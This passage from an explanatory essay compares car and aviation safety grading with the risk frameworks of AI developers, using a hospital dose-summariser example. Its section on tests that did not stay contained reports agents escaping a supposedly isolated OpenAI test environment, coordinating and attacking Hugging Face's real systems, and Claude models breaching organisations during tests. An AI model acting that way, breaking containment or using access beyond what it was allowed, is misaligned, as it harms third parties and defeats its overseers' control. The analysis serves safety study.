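
The same report found that developers define their tiers and thresholds differently, test at different intervals and leave different margins between a test result and a threshold. In principle, ASIL B requires the same standard of work from every carmaker, whereas nobody has established that OpenAI's High and a DeepMind capability level require comparable safeguards.

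In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published policies of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team works at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

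| Part of risk management | Best practice found anywhere, combined | Median developer |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment (the safeguards) | 54% | 21% |
| Identification (finding the risks) | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation (setting the thresholds) | 39% | 17% |

The best score on analysis and evaluation, the part that includes the thresholds, was lower than the best score on any other part. Stelling and colleagues wanted each developer to state how much risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity, and show that its thresholds and safeguards keep the risk below that level. All twelve scored under 25% on defining the acceptable risk, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The car standard is far more definite, at least for hardware, because it sets target failure rates. Most developers also scored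 near zero on committing to look for risks that nobody has yet identified.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have limits. They looked for written commitments but did not assess how good these were or whether the companies kept them, and the scoring involved judgement. They also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so its 34% score may not apply to the current version.

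That rewrite matters to anyone who hopes for an AI equivalent of the ASIL. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, says the original policy matched levels of capability to required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide part unilaterally. Under that part, developers should now give a strong argument that the risk is contained, because Anthropic does not think anyone can yet specify the tests and safeguards in detail.

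DeepMind's thresholds leave a lot to judgement too. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, welcomes the additions but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. OpenAI is also revising its Preparedness Framework. Much of it dates from 2023, and the company's models are now approaching or crossing its thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

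### Tests that did not stay contained

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents in an environment it believed was isolated. The agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, though they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

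Anthropic then found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. In July, Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reported that three organisations were affected and that the tests had been misconfigured. OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

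An analyst grading the July test beforehand would have rated any situation in which the agents could damage other people's computers as incredible (E0), because the agents were supposed to have no route to those computers. The method would then have required no ASIL. The car method counts a break-in only if it could injure someone, but an analyst who trusted the isolation would have made the same mistake about agents that could reach a hospital or a power station.

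Becker and colleagues' rule against shared failures is very hard to satisfy here. When a car's headlights fail, the fault can't also turn off the street lamps, but an agent that is good at finding security flaws may find one in its own enclosure. The enclosure's strength therefore depends partly on the agent's ability, so nobody could rate the controllability of that test without first knowing how capable the agents were. This is probably the best argument for grading the model first.

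The incidents don't show that AI systems can escape every deployment. The agents at Hugging Face had been given hacking tasks, and Free Press Journal describes attacks by leading models as especially likely when developers have lowered the safeguards. A summariser that can only return text to a hospital's screen has far fewer ways to escape.

They do show that a model can do damage before it has a customer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the July incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier model before continuing any reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. At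 that stage there is no hospital or pharmacist to analyse. A defender of deployment grading could reply that the training environment is itself a deployment, with its own tools and permissions, and that somebody should have graded it.

### Developers grade the deployment too

Companies that use capability thresholds also pay close attention to where the model will run. Anthropic's table has a column titled "Capability or usage threshold", and one of the four thresholds in it depends on how the system is used. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of acting on their own and of deception. A system crosses the threshold when it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to apply first to systems used widely inside AI companies, where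 they could influence how their successors are trained. The same model would not qualify without access to sensitive assets.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to outsiders. At each stage, the company judges whether its protections together are enough for the model's capabilities and access. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. Since July it has trained frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to escape. Once employees and customers use a model more widely, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. OpenAI concludes from Hugging Face that isolation alone is not enough, but most of its remedies change the deployment.

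Developers also can't decide what to allow each user from a model's ability alone. Anthropic released one model as both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in September 2026 in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

Even the thresholds that seem to describe a model by itself assume something about how it will be used. Astra is Critical "with the right tools and access". Anthropic's weapons threshold assumes a user with a science degree, and DeepMind's manipulation level mentions high-stakes contexts. Each developer has imagined a demanding deployment and asked what the model could do there. That supports the earlier argument that nobody can rate a model without imagining a use. But imagining one use per threshold is far less work than assessing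 5,000 real ones.

All of this depends on the developer controlling access. A company that runs a model on its own computers can give a security researcher one set of permissions and a student another. If it publishes the weights, every user gets the same model, so its only decision is whether to publish them.

### Two classifications in EU law

The EU AI Act classifies both uses and models. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including sorting job applications, deciding who gets into a school and assessing loan applicants. A system meant for one of these uses is normally high-risk whatever model it runs on, with exceptions for some minor tasks, such as narrow procedural ones.

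The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models by whether they pose systemic risk, meaning that their capabilities are advanced enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. That threshold doesn't account for the model's users, and it is also a crude measure of ability. Simkin and colleagues at NVIDIA preferred their own simple scores to it.

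For now, the EU requires more from the developer of a powerful model than from a company that uses one to reject job applicants, because the two sets of duties have different start dates. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Those for Annex III uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and toys, to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review gives the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

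Developers' own frameworks now also have some legal force. In the EU, according to Stelling and colleagues, developers of models with systemic risk can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice that requires them to give their frameworks to the AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and to cover internal deployments in them. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is hard to violate.

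### Who should grade, and when

Both camps accept that capabilities and surroundings matter, but they disagree about who has to do the grading and what should prompt them to repeat it.

Developers can test a model for dangerous abilities with its safeguards removed, which most customers can't. They are also the only ones who can act while the model is still in training. But only the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, knows its own patients, staff and software.

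The EU Act has a rule for changes of purpose. If a company buys a general-purpose chatbot that its supplier did not class as high-risk and starts using it to rank job applicants, the chatbot becomes a high-risk system and the company takes on the provider's duties under the Act. The rule doesn't cover changes that don't alter the purpose, such as removing a human check.

Anthropic's triggers for publishing risk analyses depend mostly on the model. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those already analysed. This last trigger depends partly on how Anthropic uses the model, but none depends on what a particular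 customer does with it.

OpenAI has proposed a trigger that depends even less on how a model is used. On 30 November 2026 it called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities until developers show sufficient safeguards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To compare models, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. A developer could calculate a model's perplexity before choosing any customers, and the result would be the same whether the model was later used in a classroom, by a pharmacist or by a patient alone.

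The hospital should also review the grade when there is a new version of the model. A lower error rate would not change the grade, but the controllability rating could change if the new version can send prescriptions or makes mistakes that are harder for the pharmacist to spot.

Changes on the ward are easier to miss. If managers remove the pharmacist's check, the supplier sees no change, so the hospital would have to treat its own staffing decision as a reason to grade the system again.

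## The case that these ratings do not fit AI

Both those who would grade the deployment and those who would grade the model expect to rank AI failures by danger. Critics doubt that the car ratings can help. Carmakers developed them for parts that break in vehicles carrying a few people each, and many AI failures involve neither a broken part nor so few people.

### Wrong without being broken

ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, in which a system departs from what its designers intended, as when a headlight goes dark. The part that contains the hazard analysis, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), excludes nominal performance, or how well the electronics do their job when nothing is wrong. A headlight that shines as designed but too dimly for the car's speed has not malfunctioned, so the standard does not cover it.

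The summariser that writes 50 milligrams instead of 5 is harder to classify. Its hardware may be sound and its code free of bugs, with the model computing what its training led it to compute. A reader could loosely call the error a malfunction, because the designers didn't intend it, but engineers would then have no faulty line of code to repair, and much of the work that an ASIL requires is meant to prevent or catch faulty lines. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) calls this an output insufficiency, a dangerous wrong output that comes from how developers trained or specified the AI.

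For cars, such cases are covered by ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard. A typical case is a camera that misses an obstacle in a certain light. The standard also covers misuse that designers could have foreseen. Analysts rate the severity and controllability of the hazardous event, and if both are above zero, they must assess the remaining risk. They don't rate exposure at this step, and they don't assign an ASIL. ISO 26262 also uses severity and controllability, and *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that ISO 21448 mostly refers back to that standard for evaluating risk.

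A test of whether the remaining risk is acceptable replaces the ASIL. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists several principles a carmaker can use. One requires the new function to be at least as safe as a competent human driver or the system it replaces, and another requires its benefits to outweigh any new risks. The carmaker then turns the principle into targets it can measure in simulation and on the road, such as no more than one undesired event per million kilometres.

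Unlike an ASIL, a SOTIF target therefore takes the error rate into account. A company that halves the number of pedestrians its detector misses moves closer to its target. Exposure can also be used again at this stage. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) describes a method that multiplies the expected values of exposure, severity and controllability for each class of scenario. In its case study, exposure came from recordings of experienced drivers on a set route, and the other two values came from simulations.

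### A QM part that can still cause a crash

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and their co-authors at the chip company Qualcomm argue that a part rated QM can still be a SOTIF problem, contrary to a common belief. Their example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only on motorways, with an AI perception system determining whether the car is on one. In their scenario, the car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, but the system places it on the motorway. The car offers hands-free driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

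In the hazard analysis, the team rated this S2, E2 and C2. The ratings sum to 6, which gives QM. The team recorded that the driver was responsible for using the feature only where it was safe. In the SOTIF analysis, the event was again rated S2 and C2. Both ratings are above zero, so the remaining risk needed assessment. The results differed because SOTIF leaves out exposure (E), so the rarity of a situation can lower an ASIL to QM but cannot exempt a carmaker from the SOTIF assessment.

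The example proves less than Abbaspour and colleagues claim, because they assumed for the sake of discussion that the remaining risk was too high and did not measure it. They also describe the SOTIF test inconsistently, in some places as severity *and* controllability above zero and in others as severity *or* controllability. The "and" version, which they use in the worked example, is more sensible, since an event that can hurt nobody needs no assessment however hard it is to control. They do establish that QM means "no special effort against malfunctions" and cannot be read as "safe".

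Their sample requirements also show how much a QM rating can leave unresolved. The system must tell motorways from other roads at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. If it classified the road five times a second, the rate at which they want it to update its confidence, it would make 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and the 99% figure would permit 1,800 errors. Only the second limit is demanding, and at 100 kilometres an hour it still allows one false classification per 1,000 kilometres. That is a thousand per million kilometres, while their sample target allows one undesired event over the same distance. A C2 rating assumes that at most 99% of drivers avoid harm, so if every false classification put a driver in danger, there would be at least ten events per million kilometres. To meet the target, at least nine in ten false classifications would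 have to be harmless or stopped by something other than the driver. The driver may also not be watching for the error, because the car has just indicated that they can let go of the wheel.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as ISO/PAS 8800, is a specification for AI in vehicles. It extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their insufficiencies. It also covers AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. Its additions include a model of what causes AI errors, a safety lifecycle, and guidance on data, testing and monitoring after release.

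The ISO document introduces no new grade. It excludes hazard analysis and risk analysis, leaving them to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. ISO also concedes that AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements, so each project has to make its own argument, with evidence, that its AI is safe enough.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, uses a stop-sign detector as its example. The vehicle's safety analysis first determines how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers then convert that limit into a requirement for single video frames, since the camera records each sign in many frames as the car approaches. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position.

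The engineers then turn these into a target for the AI component, which must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the component finds, how many of its detections are right and how accurately it locates them. The component must keep that score in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or half-hidden. The data, about 52,000 images, came from German roads, so the team removed signs that don't exist in the UK. It also added synthetic images because too few of the originals showed heavy rain. People outside the development team assembled the final test set.

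Two very different detectors could have the same 95% average. One might miss one frame in twenty at random, so it would miss all three frames in a given run about once in 8,000 times, and the car would nearly always stop. Another might find nineteen signs in every frame but never find the twentieth, because a branch hides part of it. Hawkins guards against the second problem by having the system's designers specify how many detections each sign needs, and by testing with hidden signs.

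ISO/PAS 8800 gives carmakers an answer to the complaint that AI can be wrong without malfunctioning, but few seem to have adopted it formally. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed twelve practitioners and researchers and found individuals who knew the specification, but hardly any organisations with formal procedures for following it.

Analysts can also still rate severity and controllability despite the complaint, because the patient who takes 50 milligrams is hurt just as badly whether a bug or poor training added the zero. It is harder to decide what the grade should require. A second circuit protects a headlight against a broken wire, but a second copy of the same model would not protect the patient, because it would add the same zero. Hospital managers could see from an ASIL D how much was at stake, but the supplier could not learn from it how to build a summariser that met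 that grade.

### One death or a thousand

S3 is the highest severity rating. The definition of severity refers to harm to "one or more individuals", according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), so an event that kills a thousand people gets the same rating as an event that kills one. This matters little for cars, because most crashes involve only a few people. But frontier AI policies set their thresholds well above a single death. California's SB-53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

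The exposure rating doesn't make up for this, because it ignores the size of the fleet. That is reasonable for random faults, since a larger fleet has more accidents but has them one at a time. AI errors, however, can occur in many systems at once.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a different summariser, and each summariser has a 1% chance per month of making an error that poisons one patient. About ten patients fall ill each month, and hardly ever more than 20. Now suppose all the hospitals use the same model, and the error comes from the model itself. The average is still ten patients a month, but harm occurs on average in only one month in 100, when 1,000 patients fall ill. The severity, exposure and controllability for each patient are the same in both cases, so the grade is the same.

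Simultaneous failures may also be harder to control. One hospital that spots a strange dose can warn the others, and a poisons helpline can handle ten calls. Neither helps much if every hospital has the problem on the same morning. An analyst who considered only a single patient, and assumed the helpline was free to answer, would overestimate how controllable the failure is.

This is an extreme case, because hospitals write letters differently and give the model different instructions, so a shared model wouldn't fail everywhere at once. Cars have a similar problem, since a software bug in a brake controller is in every car of that type. But the cars usually meet the conditions that trigger the bug at different times, and the first crashes can prompt a recall. A company that hosts a model can change it for every customer within an hour, though it can undo the change just as quickly. *Redefining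 Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require adding up the risk from a system as a whole. For a widely shared model, that total is the more important number.

One could extend the car industry's severity scale so that S4 meant tens of deaths, S5 hundreds and S6 thousands. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* mentions a longer scale, with five categories, that ends in "catastrophic". On the extended car scale, the chatbot attack that was rated only ASIL A, with a sum of 7, would have a sum of 10 if it could kill thousands, which is ASIL D.

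That is a better result, but the exposure rating would still not account for volume. If the same share of requests were attacks, a chatbot that handled a thousand requests a month instead of a billion would receive an attack about once in 80 years, yet both chatbots would be rated D. To separate them, analysts would have to count attacks per year instead of the share of requests that are attacks. They would then be estimating total harm, which the car ratings were never meant to measure.

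Sums could also exceed 10. An S6 event with E4 and C3 comes to 13, three steps beyond ASIL D. The hardware limits that Schildbach lists fall tenfold from ASIL C to ASIL D, and three more such steps would allow one failure in 100 billion hours. At that rate, a million machines running continuously would take more than 11 years, on average, to produce one failure.

Financial losses and lost rights would be harder to add to the scale than deaths. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises a similar mixture in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method that lists the ways a part can fail. FMEA's severity scale runs from 1 to 10 and combines annoyances, lost functions and safety failures. Analysts then multiply the severity rank by other ranks, although multiplying ranks has no defined meaning. A single AI scale that rated both a wrongful job rejection and a broken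 leg as S2 would also mix different kinds of harm. Separate scales would avoid this, but someone would still have to weigh one kind of harm against another.

### When every part works

Car analysts start with an item that malfunctions. They may miss harm that occurs while every part is doing its job.

Suppose a doctor's letter prescribes 5 milligrams of morphine, and an hour later a second letter withdraws it because the patient is allergic. The summariser copies both letters accurately. The pharmacist compares the first summary with the first letter, finds they agree, and releases it. The patient takes the morphine. The dose matched the letter and the pharmacist checked it as instructed, so an analyst looking for wrong doses would probably never list this event.

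System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts with the losses that analysts want to prevent, here an injury from a drug. Analysts then look for hazards, the conditions that could lead to a loss, such as a patient holding an instruction that the doctor has withdrawn. They restate the hazard as a constraint, in this case that no patient may hold a withdrawn instruction.

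The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what information they get back. The doctor controls the prescription through letters, and the pharmacist controls which summaries reach the patient. The pharmacist receives only one letter and its summary.

The analysts ask whether each control action could be dangerous if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, out of order, too long or cut short. Releasing a summary is unsafe if the doctor has already withdrawn the letter. Finally, they ask why a careful pharmacist might still release it. Based on the diagram, the reason is probably that the pharmacist's screen doesn't show that a later letter exists. The hospital could add software that holds back a summary while a newer letter for the same patient is waiting. The analysts would then repeat the steps with the software in place, because a hold that triggered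 too often could delay urgent medicine.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) recommends that developers do hazard analysis for any product that uses machine learning, even one that seems harmless. It would count losses such as discrimination, invasions of privacy, political polarisation and the erosion of people's skills. The car method would rate nearly all of these S0 because they involve no physical injury.

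Their example is a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They used the language model GPT-4o to help identify 20 groups of people and organisations with an interest in the chatbot, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and then merged the hazards into 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. One hazard was that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions.

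The team also examined data scientists switching the chatbot to a new model. Switching too early is an unsafe control action, and a likely cause is that the data scientists trust the new model without checking how it works with the trail database. The team had added a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot, but the analysis showed that nothing in the design ensured that anyone would look at it regularly or keep responding to its alerts.

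Hong and colleagues present this as a position paper with one illustration, so it can't show how often the method finds dangers that developers would otherwise miss. The count of 1,159 hazards partly reflects how much text a language model can generate.

It also leaves the developers with a long list of hazards in no order of priority. Hong and colleagues chose three of the 50 hazards to design controls for: poor personalisation, the lack of central monitoring, and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent. They did not choose the recommendation of trails in dangerous conditions, though it is the most likely of the four to kill someone. They only wanted to demonstrate the method, so the choice may mean little. But STPA has no ratings that would have put the dangerous trail first, whereas a severity rating of S3 would have done so on its own.

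### Using the methods together

Analysts can find hazards with STPA and then rate them for severity, exposure and controllability. Engineers already use STPA in car safety work, and ISO/PAS 8800 has an annex with an example. But different analysts might not give those hazards the same ratings.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines the car ratings with threat analysis, the car industry's method for assessing cyberattacks. The paper applies both hazard analysis and threat analysis to five known weaknesses of the neural networks that interpret camera images in highly automated cars. Threat analysts rate an attack's impact and feasibility. Rating feasibility instead of exposure suits attacks, because an attacker chooses the situation.

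| Weakness of the network | What could go wrong on the road | Highest security risk |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation: it copes badly with unfamiliar scenes | The car fails to detect an object and hits it | High |
| Efficiency: it needs a lot of computing power | The car brakes or steers too late | Medium |
| Explainability: nobody can trace its decisions | Faults stay hidden while the car is in use | Medium |
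| Plausibility: it can be confident in impossible results | The car swerves or brakes for a false obstacle | Medium |
| Robustness: small changes to an image can mislead it | A doctored image leads to a crash | High |

Pavlitska and colleagues treated these weaknesses as malfunctions, which ISO 26262 arguably does not allow, and the ratings worked well enough for most of them. They rated poor efficiency C3 because a driver could not take over in time, and implausible outputs C2 because a driver might be able to. The ratings fitted explainability less well, because it has no hazardous event of its own to rate, and the researchers acknowledge that it is not directly hazardous.

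The two methods also gave different results. Pavlitska and colleagues considered implausible outputs a fairly small safety problem but a larger security one, because an attacker could exploit them deliberately. A team that used only one method would have missed one of these findings. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings were their own judgement, and they had no accident data or outside experts to confirm them.

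Even the combination did not account for errors that many users share. In one attack, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road. In another, an attacker adds doctored images to the training data. Both received a security risk of "High", although the sticker threatens only the cars that encounter it, while the doctored images could affect every car that runs the network.

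## How an unnoticed error changes the grade

People have a better chance of dealing with a potentially fatal failure if they notice it. When both headlights fail on an unlit road, the driver knows at once. When a sticker causes a car's neural network to classify an occupied road as empty, no warning light comes on, and the driver has no reason to brake until they see the other vehicle themselves.

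The car ratings have no separate place for this difference, but it affects controllability. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, quote the definition from ISO 26262, which is the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved". Nobody can react to an error they haven't noticed, so controllability already contains detectability, the chance that a person or a check notices an error before it does harm. An analyst can therefore split the chance of avoiding harm into two parts:

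P(avoiding harm) = P(noticing the error) × P(acting correctly in time, once noticed).

This formula is an analytical step that does not come from the car standard, which requires only a single rating. It leaves out luck, such as a patient losing the tablets before taking any, because luck isn't a reaction.

### The pharmacist's two jobs

The hospital's pharmacist checks the AI summaries for tenfold dose errors. Severity is still S3 and exposure is still E4, so the grade depends on controllability. The percentages below are again illustrative.

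| Pharmacist notices | Acts correctly in time, once noticed | Avoids harm | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.4% | C1 | ASIL B |
| 95% | 99% | 94% | C2 | ASIL C |
| 80% | 99% | 79% | C3 | ASIL D |

The model gets the same share of doses wrong in every row. Out of 10,000 such errors, about 60 would harm a patient in the top row, 600 in the middle row and 2,100 in the bottom row. Almost all of the difference comes from how often someone notices the error. A pharmacist might miss more errors because the letters arrive faster, or because the screen shows the summary in large type and the letter only behind a link.

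The product can't be higher than the smaller of its two parts. If the pharmacist notices 89% of errors, the rating is C3 however well the pharmacist handles them. To reach C1, both parts must be at least 99%, or about 99.5% each if they are equal. Splitting the rating also shows managers where to spend money. A clearer screen helps a pharmacist who misses errors, while a button that stops the release helps one who spots them but can't reach the ward before the nurse gives the dose.

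A new version of the model could make fewer errors and still hurt more people. Suppose the old version gets one dose in 1,000 wrong, usually in a noticeably garbled sentence, and the pharmacist performs as in the top row. About six wrong doses per million would do harm. The new version gets only one in 10,000 wrong, but its sentences are always fluent, and the pharmacist performs as in the bottom row. About 21 wrong doses per million would do harm. The grade rises from B to D, which is the right direction because more patients would be harmed.

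But the grade would rise just as far if the new version got only one dose in 100,000 wrong. About two doses per million would then be wrong and do harm, a third of the original number. The hospital's service would be safer but have a worse grade, because the grade doesn't depend on the error rate.

### Below 90%

C3 applies whenever pharmacists stop fewer than 90% of errors, so stopping 89% gets the same rating as stopping none. Suppose a hospital redesigns the check and pharmacists notice 80% of errors instead of 30%. If they act correctly on 99% of the errors they notice, the number that do harm falls from about 7,000 in 10,000 to about 2,100, and the grade is still D. Another hospital that goes from stopping 89% of errors to stopping 91% prevents only 200 more errors in 10,000 from doing harm, but its grade improves from D to C.

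This limit follows from the factor of ten between neighbouring classes. C3 already covers cases where people fail to avoid between 10% and 100% of the harm, so there is no room for a C4. The pharmacist who stops 79% lets 21% through, while the patient with no check is exposed to all of it. That is a difference of a factor of about five, too small to span a whole class.

The limit therefore makes the grade only slightly less accurate by the scale's own standard, but it can mislead managers who use the grade to judge whether an improvement is worthwhile. The percentages would be a better guide for that decision.

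### Blank displays and false ones

Aircraft regulators have long dealt with errors that look like correct information. *AC 25-11B* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on electronic cockpit displays, separates wrong data that the system flags or the crew can easily spot from wrong data that the crew can't readily detect and assumes to be correct. It calls the second kind a misleading display.

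The guidance gives example classifications for each failure, from major through hazardous to catastrophic. For aviation's assurance levels, Lohn lists rates of roughly one failure in 100,000 hours for major, one in 10 million for hazardous and one in a billion for catastrophic.

| Information | If the display is lost | If the display is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude (the aircraft's pitch and roll), both primary displays | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic |
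| Altitude, both primary displays | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Required readings for more than one engine | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Navigation, for both pilots | Major | Major to hazardous |
| Required readings for one engine | Major | Major |
| Vertical speed | Major | Major |

Pilots know to use the standby instrument when both primary attitude displays go blank, but if both show the same wrong angle, they may steer by it until they lose control. By Lohn's rates, makers must therefore make the false display 100 to 10,000 times rarer than the blank one. For engine displays, the FAA's reason is that if the display shows more power than the engines are producing during take-off, the aircraft may run off the runway or hit an obstacle. The agency says it has upheld its classification of this error despite many challenges.

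In the bottom two rows, the blank and false displays get the same classification, so hiding an error doesn't always make it worse. Hiding it matters less when the information is less important or when the crew has another way of finding out. For example, a working warning for flying too slowly or too fast would give the crew some chance of realising that the displayed airspeed was wrong. The guidance classifies misleading airspeed on both primary displays as catastrophic when the aircraft has also lost that warning.

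A blank display can be as serious as a misleading one. Losing every attitude display, including the standby, is catastrophic because the pilots have no backup. One misleading attitude display is hazardous, but it becomes catastrophic if the standby has also failed, because the crew may be unable to tell which of the disagreeing displays is right. A hospital that compared doses from two AI summarisers would have a similar problem. A mismatch would reveal an error, but someone would still need the original letter to find out which summary was wrong.

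To prevent false displays, the FAA wants aircraft makers to build systems that check the primary flight information for errors and, when they find one, remove the number or put an X through it. A different processor from the one that produced the wrong value should flag it, and makers should consider whether two processors of the same type might fail in the same way.

A summariser could do the same by leaving the dose blank if separate software found that the dose in its summary didn't match any dose in the letter. A patient who reads only the summary can't tell that 50 milligrams is wrong, but nearly every patient would notice a missing dose, and many would ring the hospital. If between 90% and 99% rang before taking anything, the rating would fall from C3 to C2 and the grade from D to C.

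Under the FAA's approach, how easily the crew can notice a failure affects its severity rating. Aircraft makers consider the crew's workload, the alerts they receive and the motion they can feel. Carmakers rate the injury (S) separately from people's chances of avoiding it (C), so an analyst who raised the severity rating because an error was hard to spot, and also gave it a worse controllability rating, would count the same problem twice. The FAA's classifications are only examples, and they can go up or down with the design of the aircraft.

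### Giving detection a scale of its own

Other methods give detectability its own rating. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers traditionally rank severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ranks. A detection rank of 10 means the checks would almost certainly miss the fault. A deadly, rare fault that nobody could detect might score 10 × 2 × 10 = 200, and a moderate, frequent fault that checks sometimes catch might score 5 × 8 × 5 = 200. The method would then give both the same priority.

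In 2019 the car industry associations of the United States and Germany, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced multiplying the three ratings with looking them up in a table. The table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, and returns a high, medium or low priority for action. Being hard to detect can still raise an error's priority, but it can no longer make up for low severity as easily.

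The handbook also distinguishes two meanings of detection. The traditional rating measures how well the maker's own tests can find a fault before customers get the product. A supplementary version of FMEA, for monitoring and system response, rates how well the vehicle or its driver can detect a fault during use and respond in time. For the summariser, the supplier's tests belong under detection and the pharmacist's check under monitoring. A supplier who gave detection a good rating because the hospital employs a pharmacist would be confusing the two. The monitoring rating is close to controllability because it covers both noticing a fault and acting on it.

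### Detectability and the choice of human oversight

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes using risk to decide how closely people should supervise an AI system. A three-by-three table sets the risk level by combining the model's influence, which is the weight its output carries compared with other evidence, and the consequence of a wrong decision. The consequence depends on how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and whether anyone can detect the error before it does harm.

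At the highest levels, a person keeps authority over the decision and the AI only advises. At middle levels, a person approves each output before anyone acts on it. At the lowest, the AI works by itself while people watch for anomalies.

Detectability appears in the definition but has no scale in the table. An analyst has to combine severity, probability and detectability into one rating of "low", "medium" or "high" without a rule for doing so. The paper's three examples don't help, because they leave out how detectable the errors are. For bank loans, Kandikatla and Radeljić rate the consequence high, citing financial losses, penalties and breaches of fair-lending rules. But one kind of lending error is much easier to detect than the other. The bank finds out that the model wrongly approved a loan when the borrower stops paying, but it may never find out about a wrong refusal, because the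 applicant gets no chance to repay.

The method can also become circular, because detectability helps determine how much oversight a system needs, and oversight makes many errors detectable. A hospital with a pharmacist could rate wrong doses as easy to detect, obtain a lower risk level, and conclude that nobody needs to approve each summary. If it then moved the pharmacist elsewhere, the errors would no longer be easy to detect. Car analysts avoid this problem by leaving an item's own safety mechanisms out of its grade. An analyst grading an AI system would likewise have to rate detectability as if the human check under discussion did not exist.

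### NVIDIA's hazard score

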